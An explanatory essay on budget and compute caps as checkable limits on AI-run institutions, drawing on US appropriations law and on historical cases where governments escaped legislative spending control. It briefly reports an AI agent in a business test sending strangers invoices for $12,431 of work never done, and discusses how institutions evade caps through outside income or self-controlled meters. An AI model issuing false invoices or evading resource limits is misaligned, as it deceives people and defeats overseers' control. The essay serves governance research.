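# Budget and Compute Caps as Externally Checkable Limits on AI-Run Institutions

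## What a resource cap is and why outsiders could check it

An AI-run institution is an organisation in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, even if humans are formally in charge. The people answerable for it, such as a minister or a board of trustees, may be unable to follow its reasoning. Some writers on AI governance therefore look for limits that an outsider can check by counting. One such limit is a resource cap, a fixed upper bound on the money, chips, computation or energy an institution may hold or use. An auditor can establish that an agency has overspent without understanding what it did with the money, and these writers hope the same would be true of computation.

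The difficulty with following the reasoning is partly technical. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives its own view and not the UN's, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that present methods for examining the inner workings of an AI model cannot reliably verify those workings to another party. Even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. But the board counts the amount of computing power in use among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon.

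The other difficulty is the number of decisions. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own, already make countless decisions that no human reviews. People delegate to agents so that they don't have to review each decision. Being able to see exactly how a model works would not help an overseer who has no time to look.

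### AI-run institutions today

The AI-run institutions that exist are small and commercial, and none is a security agency. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real settings, put an agent powered by Google's Gemini model in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. The agent hired staff, secured permits and ordered stock, while humans did the physical work and took its instructions over a messaging app. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. By mid-May, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), it had spent more than $16,000 and brought in $5,700.

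Andon Labs ran a larger test at the end of November. Fifteen AI-run businesses each started with $1,000, a bank account and the ability to launch more agents, and ran for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

AI agents are improving quickly at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks of about one human work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still do worse than people at work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer, which includes much of what a public agency does.

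The closest proposal to an AI-run institution is the "A-corp" from Arbel and colleagues, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. The human owner would give that certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions down to other AIs. The proposal concerns liability for harm, not security agencies. But it assumes that agents need resources whatever their goals are and that an AI cannot run without computing power, and this premise also supports resource caps.

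### The parts of a cap

A cap is defined by the quantity it limits, the period it covers, the body that sets it and the body that measures it. In the November test, the quantity was money, the period was 77 hours, and Andon Labs both set the limit and measured the spending. Legislatures have long set the quantity and the period for ordinary agencies through appropriations, which are laws that permit a stated amount of spending for a stated purpose within a stated time.

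The choice of which resource to cap matters because a cap on cash alone can miss most of what an agent consumes. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a test from July 2026, an agent had $350 in cash and unlimited tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that AI companies bill for. Over 24 hours, its cash fell by $99.50 while it read 320.7 million tokens. In the sequel, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents received $300 each, or $2,100 in all. They spent about $360 on transactions, while the computing needed to run them cost about $2,800, more than all the cash they had. An inspector who audited only the bank accounts would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the total spending.

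A cap's period determines whether it is a one-time amount or an allowance that renews. The Stockholm café had a one-time amount, and most of it was gone in a month. With an annual allowance, the agent could have made the same mistakes every year.

If an institution measures its own compliance with a cap, outsiders still have to take its word. Some arrangements among AI developers already fall between self-measurement and outside measurement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing power between uses and says it plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

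### Limits that resemble a cap

A threshold is an amount of computation above which extra duties apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The developer may then train a model ten times as large. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a similar reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler favour thresholds because they trigger scrutiny without deciding the remedy. They argue that computation generally should not decide the remedy, since it is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. That reservation weighs more heavily against a cap, which has no second stage at which someone looks more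 closely.

Other limits apply to what computing is used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies restrict the share of their computing that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration, that share drops from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Such a rule requires somebody to decide what each job was for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which activities count, and concede that counting everything an AI company does would be a very simple definition that meets all their requirements. That definition would turn the limit into a cap on total computing. They prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to use the remaining computing for safety research and for access for outside users. A cap on the total is easy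 to check, but it doesn't distinguish between these uses and making models more capable.

A limit on permitted actions forbids particular conduct at any price. Andon Labs barred its fifteen businesses from cold outreach, that is, from contacting strangers to sell to them. Money caps cannot do this work, since much harmful conduct is cheap. One of the agents in the Bottleneck Labs test, with its $300, sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had never done. (The testers voided them at once.)

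A newer proposal would limit capability itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees three drawbacks in using loss. One is that it describes a model before the later training that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. Direct tests of ability also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Chips and kilowatts are easier to count, although they are only indirect measures of capability.

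### Chips, operations and megawatts

"Compute" means computing power used for AI. It comes from specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres.

The chips do two kinds of work. Training makes or improves a model by exposing it to large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or choose an agent's next step. A single training run takes far more computing than a single inference, but inferences are so numerous that they take up most AI computing overall. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that 90% of its machine-learning workload was inference.

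An AI-run institution's daily deliberation is inference. If it buys finished models from a developer, it may do no training at all. The thresholds in the EU and US rules count training operations, so they would not cover its daily work.

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Speed is FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, and the difference is that between distance and speed. Heim and Koessler give an example. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of an earlier generation, has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. There are 604,800 seconds in a week, so one chip running for a week performs

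312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At that rate, about 53,000 such chips would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ in a week, or roughly a thousand would reach it in a year.

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so the same job comes to about nine million chip-hours. This unit suits record-keeping, and Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job in it. But chips differ in speed, so anyone adding up chip-hours from different chip models has to weight them by speed first.

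Megawatts measure electrical power, the rate at which a site draws energy. Sastry and colleagues consider a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. A machine with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 machines draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Over a week, that comes to about 4,300 megawatt-hours of energy.

| | At one moment | Added up over a period |
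|---|---|---|
| Chips | chips installed | chip-hours |
| Computation | FLOP/s | FLOP |
| Electricity | megawatts | megawatt-hours |

A cap can use any cell of this table. Limits from the left-hand column restrict how much an institution can do at once, while those from the right-hand column restrict how much it does in total. Under a limit on the total, an institution could still use up a year's allowance in one month.

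### Why compute, and for whom

The standard case for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Large-scale AI compute is detectable because it needs large buildings. The biggest systems of 2024 had tens of thousands of chips and drew as much power as tens of thousands of US households, in facilities that could cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there.

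Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object. Whoever holds it can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one user's work is unavailable to anyone else. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

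The most important property for a cap is quantifiability. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a measurable speed and memory. They have no comparable way to measure talent or the quality of an idea. Sastry and colleagues add a fourth point, about the market. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority, so it is easier to know where new chips go.

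This argument was about AI developers. Sastry and colleagues define "policymaker" widely enough to include standard-setters and company executives as well as states, but the organisations being overseen in their account are human ones that build models or offer them to users. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the same properties for much the same purpose, with rival states in mind. Neither work deals with humans overseeing an institution that AI systems run, and some of the properties apply to that case better than others.

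Counting is the check that applies best to AI-run institutions, because a chip has the same rated speed whoever uses it. Detection depends on the size of the operation. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and they expect compute governance to work less well on small deployments. An agency running millions of agents would be hard to hide, but one that did harm with a few racks of equipment would not show up on a satellite image or stand out on a power bill.

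Exclusion is the most doubtful of the three, because whoever holds the chips controls it. If the institution rents its computing from a cloud company, that company can cut it off. If it runs its own data centre, it controls its own access. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues describe would own their compute, and the AIs in charge would have strong reasons to guard it. A security agency would also have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that even a computing site's location or capacity can reveal sensitive information.

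The usefulness of a cap depends on whether it keeps restraining the institution and whether outsiders can measure what the institution consumes without relying on meters and logs that the institution controls. A cap restrains an institution only when the institution would do more if the cap were higher. That seems never to have happened in the November test, where the largest loss on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page was $503, about half of that business's starting money. A computing cap that restrains an institution in its first year may also stop doing so later, as better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations.

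## How legislatures limit agencies through appropriations

Legislatures have capped the money available to armies and other specialised agencies for more than three centuries. People run these agencies, but the evidence bears on AI-run institutions because legislators have to hold an agency to a limit even though they usually know far less about its work than its staff do. Americans call this control over spending the power of the purse, and Congress has written it into a detailed set of laws.

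### Parliament, Congress and the army

English kings once drew considerable income from Crown lands and other hereditary revenues, and judges told Charles I that in times of peril he could tax his subjects for warships on his own authority. Stiff (2020), in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, traces American practice back to the Bill of Rights of 1689, which made it illegal to raise money for the Crown without Parliament's grant, or for longer than Parliament had granted. The same statute outlawed a standing army in peacetime unless Parliament consented, so a king needed Parliament to approve both the army and the money to pay for it.

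Parliament gave up some of this control by granting revenue for a monarch's whole reign. Queen Anne received customs duties for life in 1702, and historians contend that her Hanoverian successors used such income to influence members of Parliament. In France, the Estates General, the national assembly, had granted the kings permanent sources of revenue. This left it with little to bargain with, and the kings ruled without convening it from 1614 to 1789.

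The Appropriations Clause of the US Constitution binds the whole government and allows no money to leave the Treasury "but in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A separate clause lets Congress raise and support armies but forbids any appropriation for that use to run longer than two years. House terms are also two years, so every newly elected House has to vote on whether to keep funding the army. The two-year limit is an early budget limit on an armed institution. It puts no ceiling on the amount, and a member of Congress can check compliance by looking at the dates an appropriation covers. For other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Constitution leaves the length of funding to Congress.

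### One sum of money from law to payment

The Office of Legal Counsel gives the executive branch legal advice. Its 2001 opinion, *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act to a Violation of a Condition*, concerns money that Congress provided to the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the immigration agency of the time. In the Justice Department's appropriations act for 2000, Congress gave the INS $1,107,429,000 for salaries and expenses for the Border Patrol and four other programmes. Like appropriations generally, this one limited how much the agency could spend, what it could spend the money on, and when.

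An appropriation is legal authority to make commitments and then draw on the Treasury to pay for them, as *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) explains. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes this reference. No cash moves when the appropriation becomes law. The Treasury gives each appropriation an account symbol, a code that identifies the responsible agency, the period and the type of fund. Financial documents carry this code, so an auditor can trace a payment back to the law that allowed it.

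The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, next apportions the appropriation by dividing it into instalments, often by fiscal quarter, and the agency then allocates its share among its programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025). An even split would have given the INS about $277 million a quarter. OMB can also divide money by activity, or by both period and activity. Apportionments must be in writing. In 1993 GAO found that an agency had broken the law by committing money after OMB had approved an increase orally but before the written approval arrived.

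The agency can now incur obligations, which are commitments that the government is legally bound to pay. It incurs them when it signs a contract or awards a grant, and as its employees work. The limit applies to both obligations and payments. An agency that signs a contract it can't afford therefore breaks the law on the day it signs, even if the bill arrives a year later.

When the bill comes, a certifying official approves the payment and a disbursing official makes it. If the payment was illegal, the certifying official may have to repay it personally. When the appropriation's period ends, which for much of the government is the fiscal year ending on 30 September, the agency can no longer make new commitments with that money. It may use what remains for five more fiscal years, but only to settle commitments from the original period. GAO can audit the spending and rule on whether it was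 legal.

### What the main statutes forbid

The Purpose Statute forbids agencies from using an appropriation for anything except the object for which Congress made it, unless another law allows it. The rule dates from March 1797, when Congress was considering money to finish two frigates, the *Constitution* and the *Constellation*. Leading members of the House did not want the ships manned and sent to sea, and Representative Albert Gallatin warned that the president might use the army's appropriations to pay for that. Congress therefore required that each sum in the act be spent only on its stated object. The House declined to repeat the restriction the following year, for fear of hampering the War Department, but Congress made it permanent for the whole government in 1809.

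How much this rule restrains an agency depends on how broadly Congress words the appropriation. The Indian Health Service, which had a single appropriation for all its necessary expenses, closed a programme that treated Native American children in the Southwest and reassigned the staff to national work. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review that choice. Stiff describes another case, in which GAO allowed money appropriated for two ships to be spent on one of them, although a congressional committee's report had divided it between the two. Only the text of the statute binds the agency. However, an agency may not move money from one appropriation to another without specific authority.

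The Antideficiency Act limits how much agencies can spend and when. It forbids officials to commit or spend more than is available in an appropriation, to commit money before Congress has appropriated it, or to exceed an apportionment. Congress passed the first version in 1870 because agencies kept using up a year's money early and then asking for more, which Congress felt obliged to provide. The Act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property, because unpaid work can lead to later claims for wages. In 1884, for example, temporary workers in the government's Indian Office, which had no funds to pay them, sent Congress a claim for their wages.

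The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 deals with the opposite problem, a president who refuses to spend what Congress has appropriated. By 1973 the Nixon administration was withholding between $12 billion and $18 billion. The Act lets the president withhold money in only two ways, both of which require a message to Congress. The president may delay spending for certain reasons, such as saving money through efficiency, but not past the end of the fiscal year. Or the president may ask Congress to cancel the money, and may withhold it for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree in that time, the president must release the money. GAO and OMB have disagreed about whether a president may make the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires during the wait.

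*GAO's role in appropriations oversight* (Pasachoff, Schulman and Superable, 2025) describes the Antideficiency and Impoundment Control Acts as making Congress's choices mandatory, so an agency may not spend more than Congress provided or, ordinarily, less. A resource cap on an AI-run institution would need only the rule against overspending, since the rule against underspending protects programmes that Congress wants carried out.

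### Caps inside an appropriation

The INS law also limited each employee's overtime pay to $30,000 in calendar year 2000. If the agency had paid someone $31,000 in overtime while hundreds of millions of dollars remained in the account, it would have broken that limit. The Office of Legal Counsel said it had not previously faced the difficult question of whether such a payment would also violate the Antideficiency Act, which requires agencies to report violations to Congress and carries possible criminal penalties.

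It defined an "internal cap" as a ban on spending more than a set amount of an agency's funds for a particular purpose, and a "condition" as a ban on spending any of them for a particular purpose. The answer then depended on what "available" means in the Act. On one reading, money is available if the agency has not yet committed it, so the Act applies only to agencies that run out of money. On the other, money is available only for lawful uses, so any overtime dollar beyond the first 30,000 is unavailable, however much is in the account.

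The office chose the second reading and concluded that breaking an internal cap or a condition in an appropriations act would generally violate the Antideficiency Act. It reasoned that the Act refers to an amount available "for the expenditure or obligation", and that those words would add almost nothing if only the total mattered. It also relied on the Act's history. When Congress strengthened the Act in 1905, members complained about a navy official who had used ship-maintenance money to put two sights on guns for which Congress had authorised one. They wanted to stop such unauthorised spending as well as overspending in total. The office left some questions open, including whether trivial or accidental breaches count.

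In 2007 the same office considered whether the Environmental Protection Agency could serve light refreshments to people from outside the government at its conferences. It concluded that this would break a permanent statute but not the Antideficiency Act, because the prohibition was not in the appropriation that supplied the money. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009) rejects this argument. GAO concluded that if any law forbids an agency to use its appropriations for a purpose, the agency has no money available for that purpose, and spending on it violates the Act. GAO pointed to a ban on propaganda by the Defense Department, which Congress had enacted every year in the department's appropriations act and then made permanent in a different law in 2008. Under the office's reasoning, the department would no longer have to report violations of the ban under the Antideficiency Act, although Congress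 had meant to make the ban last.

The 2001 opinion and the 2009 decision therefore agree about internal caps. GAO cites the 2001 opinion with approval but disagrees with the 2007 opinion. The Congressional Research Service points out that the dispute matters in practice because Congress often puts spending limits in laws other than appropriations acts. In the Justice Department's view, breaking one of those limits is still illegal but does not trigger the Antideficiency Act's reporting duty or penalties. Anyone who wanted to limit an agency's spending on computing would have reason to put the limit in the act that funds the agency, because both GAO and the Justice Department would then treat a breach as a violation of the Antideficiency Act.

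Limits inside an appropriation can be very small. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) includes a report from the National Science Foundation, which had to notify Congress before spending more than $5,000 on furnishing its director's office. During the pandemic it spent $38,666.73 on equipment for remote meetings and other needs without notifying Congress. The Department of Labor had to give notice before adding $500,000 or 10%, whichever was less, to an existing programme. It moved $498,095 into a training grant, which was under $500,000 but over the 10% limit. Both limits are thresholds, since a notice would have made the spending legal, but checking them takes the same arithmetic as checking a cap.

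### Checking without expertise

The largest violation in that compilation shows how little an overseer needs to know about an agency's field. On 26 September 2019 the board of the Export-Import Bank, which lends money to support American exports, approved a $5 billion loan for a natural gas facility in Mozambique. The bank had planned to approve the loan in the next fiscal year. When the board approved it early, the bank had enough appropriated money but not enough apportioned by OMB, and it later reported a violation of $4.884 billion. A reviewer could establish this by comparing the date and size of the loan with one OMB document, without judging whether the loan was a good investment.

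The comparison works because nearly all the money comes from one treasury. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, an agency that receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury unless Congress has allowed the agency to keep it. Otherwise an agency could get around its limit by spending the fines and fees it collected. The rule also covers money the agency never handles. GAO found that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, had violated the rule by arranging for its landlords to pay some of its bills. Congress has made exceptions, such as letting the Interior Department spend national park entrance fees without a further vote, but because Congress grants them itself, it can know where to look for the money. Computing has no equivalent of the Treasury. An institution can buy chips from one company and rent them from another, and neither transaction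 has to pass through a common account unless someone creates one.

A second safeguard is that other bodies also keep records of an agency's funding. The Treasury assigns the codes, OMB sets the instalments, and Congress has the text of its own law. An outsider can compare these records with what the agency reports. GAO did so for the Department of Energy. The department's figures for its 2025 funding differed from what Congress had appropriated by hundreds of millions of dollars across six offices, according to E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*. The mismatch alone did not prove overspending, but GAO told the department to report a violation to the extent that it had committed or spent the extra money.

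This separation is incomplete, because agencies still run the systems that record their commitments day by day. The Army National Guard used one such system to track bonuses that its units in the states and territories were authorised to grant. The system was offline for much of 2021 and 2022, so nobody could see that the units had reached the limit, and nobody stopped them. They promised $102 million more than Congress had appropriated, a small overrun of about 0.6% of the two years' appropriations.

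Annual appropriations give the legislature another kind of leverage because they expire. If Congress does nothing, the appropriation ends and the agency has to ask for another. Congress can simply withhold its vote, without proving that the agency did anything wrong or understanding its work well enough to argue with it, though this hurts everyone who depends on the agency. Parliament lost this advantage when it voted Queen Anne her customs duties for life. Some American agencies have also had permanent appropriations or money with no end date, and for them the annual vote matters less.

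The last safeguard is personal liability. An official who breaks the Antideficiency Act can face suspension or dismissal, and one who does so knowingly and willfully can face a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison. In practice, the penalties are much weaker. GAO's *Testimony before the House Committee on the Budget* (2021) stated that, to GAO's knowledge, the Justice Department had never charged anyone under the Act. Stiff found that when agencies discipline anyone at all, they usually choose something mild, such as a letter of censure. The official responsible for the National Guard's $102 million received a verbal reprimand.

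The duty to repay an illegal payment probably does more to make officials careful. They can protect themselves by asking GAO in advance whether a payment is legal, since GAO will not later hold them liable for one it has approved. Pasachoff and colleagues examined 126 GAO decisions about conduct between January 2013 and January 2025 and found that agencies themselves had requested 52 of them, almost as many as Congress had. They attribute this to the protection a favourable decision gives. The number overstates the effect somewhat, because 22 of the 52 requests came from inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, who have other reasons to ask. The other 30 came from elsewhere in the agencies, including from officials who approve payments.

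An AI system that approved payments would have no salary or savings from which to repay anything. An AI-run institution could keep personal liability as a safeguard only if a named human had to sign for its spending and could refuse.

Limits of purpose are harder to check than limits of amount and time. Many of the disputes in the GAO decisions were about purpose, ranging from whether an agency could buy bottled water to whether the Defense Department could use $2.5 billion from a drug-interdiction account for a wall on the southern border. Settling them takes lawyers who can read a statute closely, but usually not experts in what the money is spent on. Where Congress has provided one large sum for many purposes, even the courts defer to the agency on how to spend it, and in *Lincoln v. Vigil* the Supreme Court gave the agency's expertise as a reason. Proposals to limit the share of computing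 that AI companies use to make their models more capable are also limits of purpose, so they are hard to check too.

### GAO's powers

Congress created GAO in 1921 so that an officer responsible only to Congress would check how the executive branch used public funds. That officer, the Comptroller General, heads GAO and can investigate anything to do with the receipt, payment or use of public money. GAO audits agencies and issues legal decisions on whether particular spending is allowed. It also reviews the president's messages about withheld money and reports to Congress when the president has withheld money without sending one. Since 2004 agencies have had to send GAO a copy of every Antideficiency Act report, and they submitted nine in fiscal year 2025.

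GAO can do this work because it is independent of the executive. Politicians have accused it of bias, but Pasachoff and colleagues found no evidence of this across the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, although most requests from Congress came from the party opposed to the president.

GAO cannot enforce most of its conclusions. It may sue to make the executive branch release illegally withheld money. When an agency overspends, GAO's main recourse is to publish its finding and inform Congress, and neither the executive branch nor the courts have to accept its reading of the law. In 2019, OMB told agencies to report violations GAO found only if the agencies agreed, in consultation with OMB, that a violation had occurred. By April 2021, GAO had told Congress of six violations that agencies had failed to report. GAO also depends on agencies for facts. Its general counsel said in *Testimony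 before the House Committee on the Budget* (2020) that agencies had been slow to answer GAO's questions and sometimes had not answered at all.

Enforcement is left to Congress, which can cut the agency's funding. In 2011 GAO found that the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy had spent money on dealings with China that Congress had prohibited. The Justice Department had already issued an opinion that the prohibition could not apply because the office was carrying out the president's constitutional powers. Congress cut the office's appropriations by about a third, and did not have to win the constitutional argument first. In 2014 GAO found that the Defense Department had illegally transferred five detainees from Guantanamo Bay to Qatar without giving the required notice. The House then voted 249 to 163 to condemn the transfer, which was already complete.

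Agencies can also report violations years late. The Department of Labor moved its $498,095 in September 2017 and reported the violation to GAO in October 2024. The Export-Import Bank took more than five years to report its loan. The Department of Agriculture spent $951 million outside its apportionments between 2018 and 2024 before reporting the problem in January 2025.

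## When control of the budget has failed

Most reported breaches of American spending limits are small accidents. Candreva (2019), in *The Federal Antideficiency Act at 150*, examined the 228 violations that agencies reported for fiscal years 2006 to 2017. They totalled $9.9 billion, but at the eight agencies with more than three violations, they came to only 0.062% of the agencies' budgets. The largest violation, $1.6 billion at NASA, was a matter of timing, and OMB corrected it with a new apportionment. Candreva concludes that the Antideficiency Act still stops agencies from overspending.

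Those agencies were mostly trying to obey, since nearly every report called the violation unintentional. A cap on an AI-run institution would also have to hold if the institution wanted more than it had. The better evidence on whether limits hold in that case comes from governments and agencies, all run by people, that had their own reasons to escape the legislature's control.

### Income of its own

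In the early 1980s the Reagan administration was arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress responded with a series of spending restrictions known as the Boland Amendments. It capped the intelligence agencies' spending on the rebels' military operations at $24 million for fiscal year 1984. The CIA had used up the money by the middle of 1984. That October Congress banned such spending by the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency involved in intelligence.

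The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, then found money that Congress had not provided. Saudi Arabia had started paying the Contras $1 million a month in the summer of 1984 and gave $32 million in all, and Taiwan added $2 million. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the council's staff, worked with a retired general, Richard Secord, who ran a private network with its own aircraft, airstrip, ship and Swiss bank accounts. In 1985 and 1986 the administration also secretly sold missiles to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. Congressional investigators calculated that the network made about $16 million on these sales and spent at least $3.8 million of it on the Contras.

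None of this money passed through an account that Congress could audit. The operation became public because Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its supply planes in October 1986 and captured a crew member, and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales a month later. A White House lawyer had argued that the ban did not cover the National Security Council because the council was not an intelligence agency. The ban also carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied mainly on other offences, such as lying to Congress. Appeal courts threw out the convictions of North and his superior, John Poindexter, because testimony they had given Congress under immunity might have influenced the witnesses against them. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in 1992.

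The British Crown had used outside money in much the same way. At the House Budget Committee's hearing *Protecting Congress’ Power of the Purse and the Rule of Law* (2020), the law professor Josh Chafetz said that colonial assemblies in America resisted royal officials by cutting their salaries to nothing and even refusing to pay the rent on a governor's house. The Crown began to pay colonial judges itself, which the Declaration of Independence lists among the colonists' complaints.

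An agency can also lawfully have its own income. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to police lenders. It deliberately kept the bureau's funding out of annual appropriations, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory in Rise Economy* (2026). The bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for the amount the bureau reasonably needs, up to a ceiling. Lenders' associations argued that this violated the Appropriations Clause. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2, holding that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it.

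The bureau's cap therefore has no expiry date. Congress can still lower it, but only by passing a new law, as it did in July 2025 when it cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. If the bureau relied on an annual appropriation, its critics could cut its funding just by blocking the appropriation.

The income was less secure against the president, who chooses the person who has to ask for it. In 2025 that person was Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director and the head of OMB. On 7 November the Office of Legal Counsel adopted the theory that the Federal Reserve could fund the bureau only out of profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the accepted view until then had been that revenue was enough. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the new theory on 30 December. In a passage that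 Banking Dive quotes, she pointed out that the transfers had continued without trouble since 2011, including the years after 2022 when the Federal Reserve's interest costs exceeded its earnings.

A California judge agreed with her in March 2026 and ordered the bureau to keep requesting money, with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). The government appealed in May (Ballard Spahr, *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila’s Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit*, 2026). In September an Oregon judge became the third to rule against the cut-off (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026), although by then the administration had suspended the policy. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) sets out the opposing case, that funding the bureau while the Federal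 Reserve has no profits itself raises a problem under the Appropriations Clause.

### Spending without consent

Prussia's constitution of 1850 required the king and both houses of parliament to agree on a budget law every year. In the early 1860s King Wilhelm I wanted a larger army with longer service, and the liberal majority in the lower house objected. On 23 September 1862 the house voted 308 to 11 to remove the money for the army's reorganisation from the budget. The king appointed Otto von Bismarck to lead the government the same day.

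Bismarck argued that the constitution had a gap, because it required the king and both houses to agree on a budget but did not provide for a year in which they failed to agree. Since the state could not stop, he reasoned, the king had to keep governing and spending. Another article kept existing taxes in force until a new law changed them, so officials who answered to the king could go on collecting taxes and paying the army. A growing economy brought in more revenue each year. When the lower house refused a loan of 12 million thalers for a war against Denmark in January 1864, the government paid for the war out of its revenues and reserves.

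This lasted four years, during which the deputies had a right to vote on the budget but no way to stop payments. After Prussia defeated Austria in July 1866, Bismarck asked parliament to approve the spending retrospectively, and the lower house agreed by 230 votes to 75. By asking, he conceded that the spending had needed approval, but by then the army that the deputies had refused to fund had won two wars.

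American presidents of both parties have also spent money that Congress did not provide. Under the health insurance law of 2010, the Obama administration asked Congress for money to reimburse insurers, and Congress left it out of the appropriations. The administration paid the insurers billions of dollars anyway. The House of Representatives sued and won in 2016, but the judge suspended the order during the appeal, and the two sides settled in December 2017. Candreva notes that this violation, far larger than most, was missing from the GAO database used for the count of 228. This omission weakens the conclusion that the Act stops overspending, because the count depends on agencies reporting their own violations.

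In October 2025, two weeks into a government shutdown, the account for military pay was empty. President Trump had the troops paid from money for research and development, which Kogan (2025), in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military*, considers illegal. The Pentagon also accepted a private donation towards the cost, and The Independent reported that experts saw at least three likely violations of the Antideficiency Act in the arrangement. The administration replied that the research money was still available in the new fiscal year and had a reasonable, logical connection to military pay. David Super, a budget law scholar at Georgetown, observed in Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025) that Congress's remedy of withholding appropriations fails against an administration willing to spend without them.

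### Money granted years ahead

The annual vote gives a legislature leverage only if the agency needs the money that year. In July 2025 Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) about $75 billion, on top of an annual budget of around $10 billion. The money came through a reconciliation law, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. ICE can commit it until September 2029, by which time voters will have elected two new Houses of Representatives. The Constitution's two-year limit on army funding would have ruled out such a grant for soldiers, but it does not apply to immigration officers.

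Annual appropriations lapsed on 1 October 2025 for about six weeks, the longest full shutdown in American history. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026) explains that activities an agency can fund with money from an earlier law are exempt from a shutdown. ICE continued arrests and deportations, and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, paid officers with money from an earlier reconciliation law. Many of them would have had to work anyway under the Antideficiency Act's exception for emergencies, but without the advance funding they would have gone unpaid until Congress acted.

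The next lapse was closer to a direct test of the power to withhold funding. Early in 2026, Senate Democrats withheld their votes from the Department of Homeland Security's annual appropriation because they wanted new limits on how immigration agents operated. The department's funding lapsed on 14 February. ICE, the senators' target and the agency best able to withstand a lapse, kept operating on its reserve. The lapse did more harm to parts of the department without a comparable reserve, such as airport screening.

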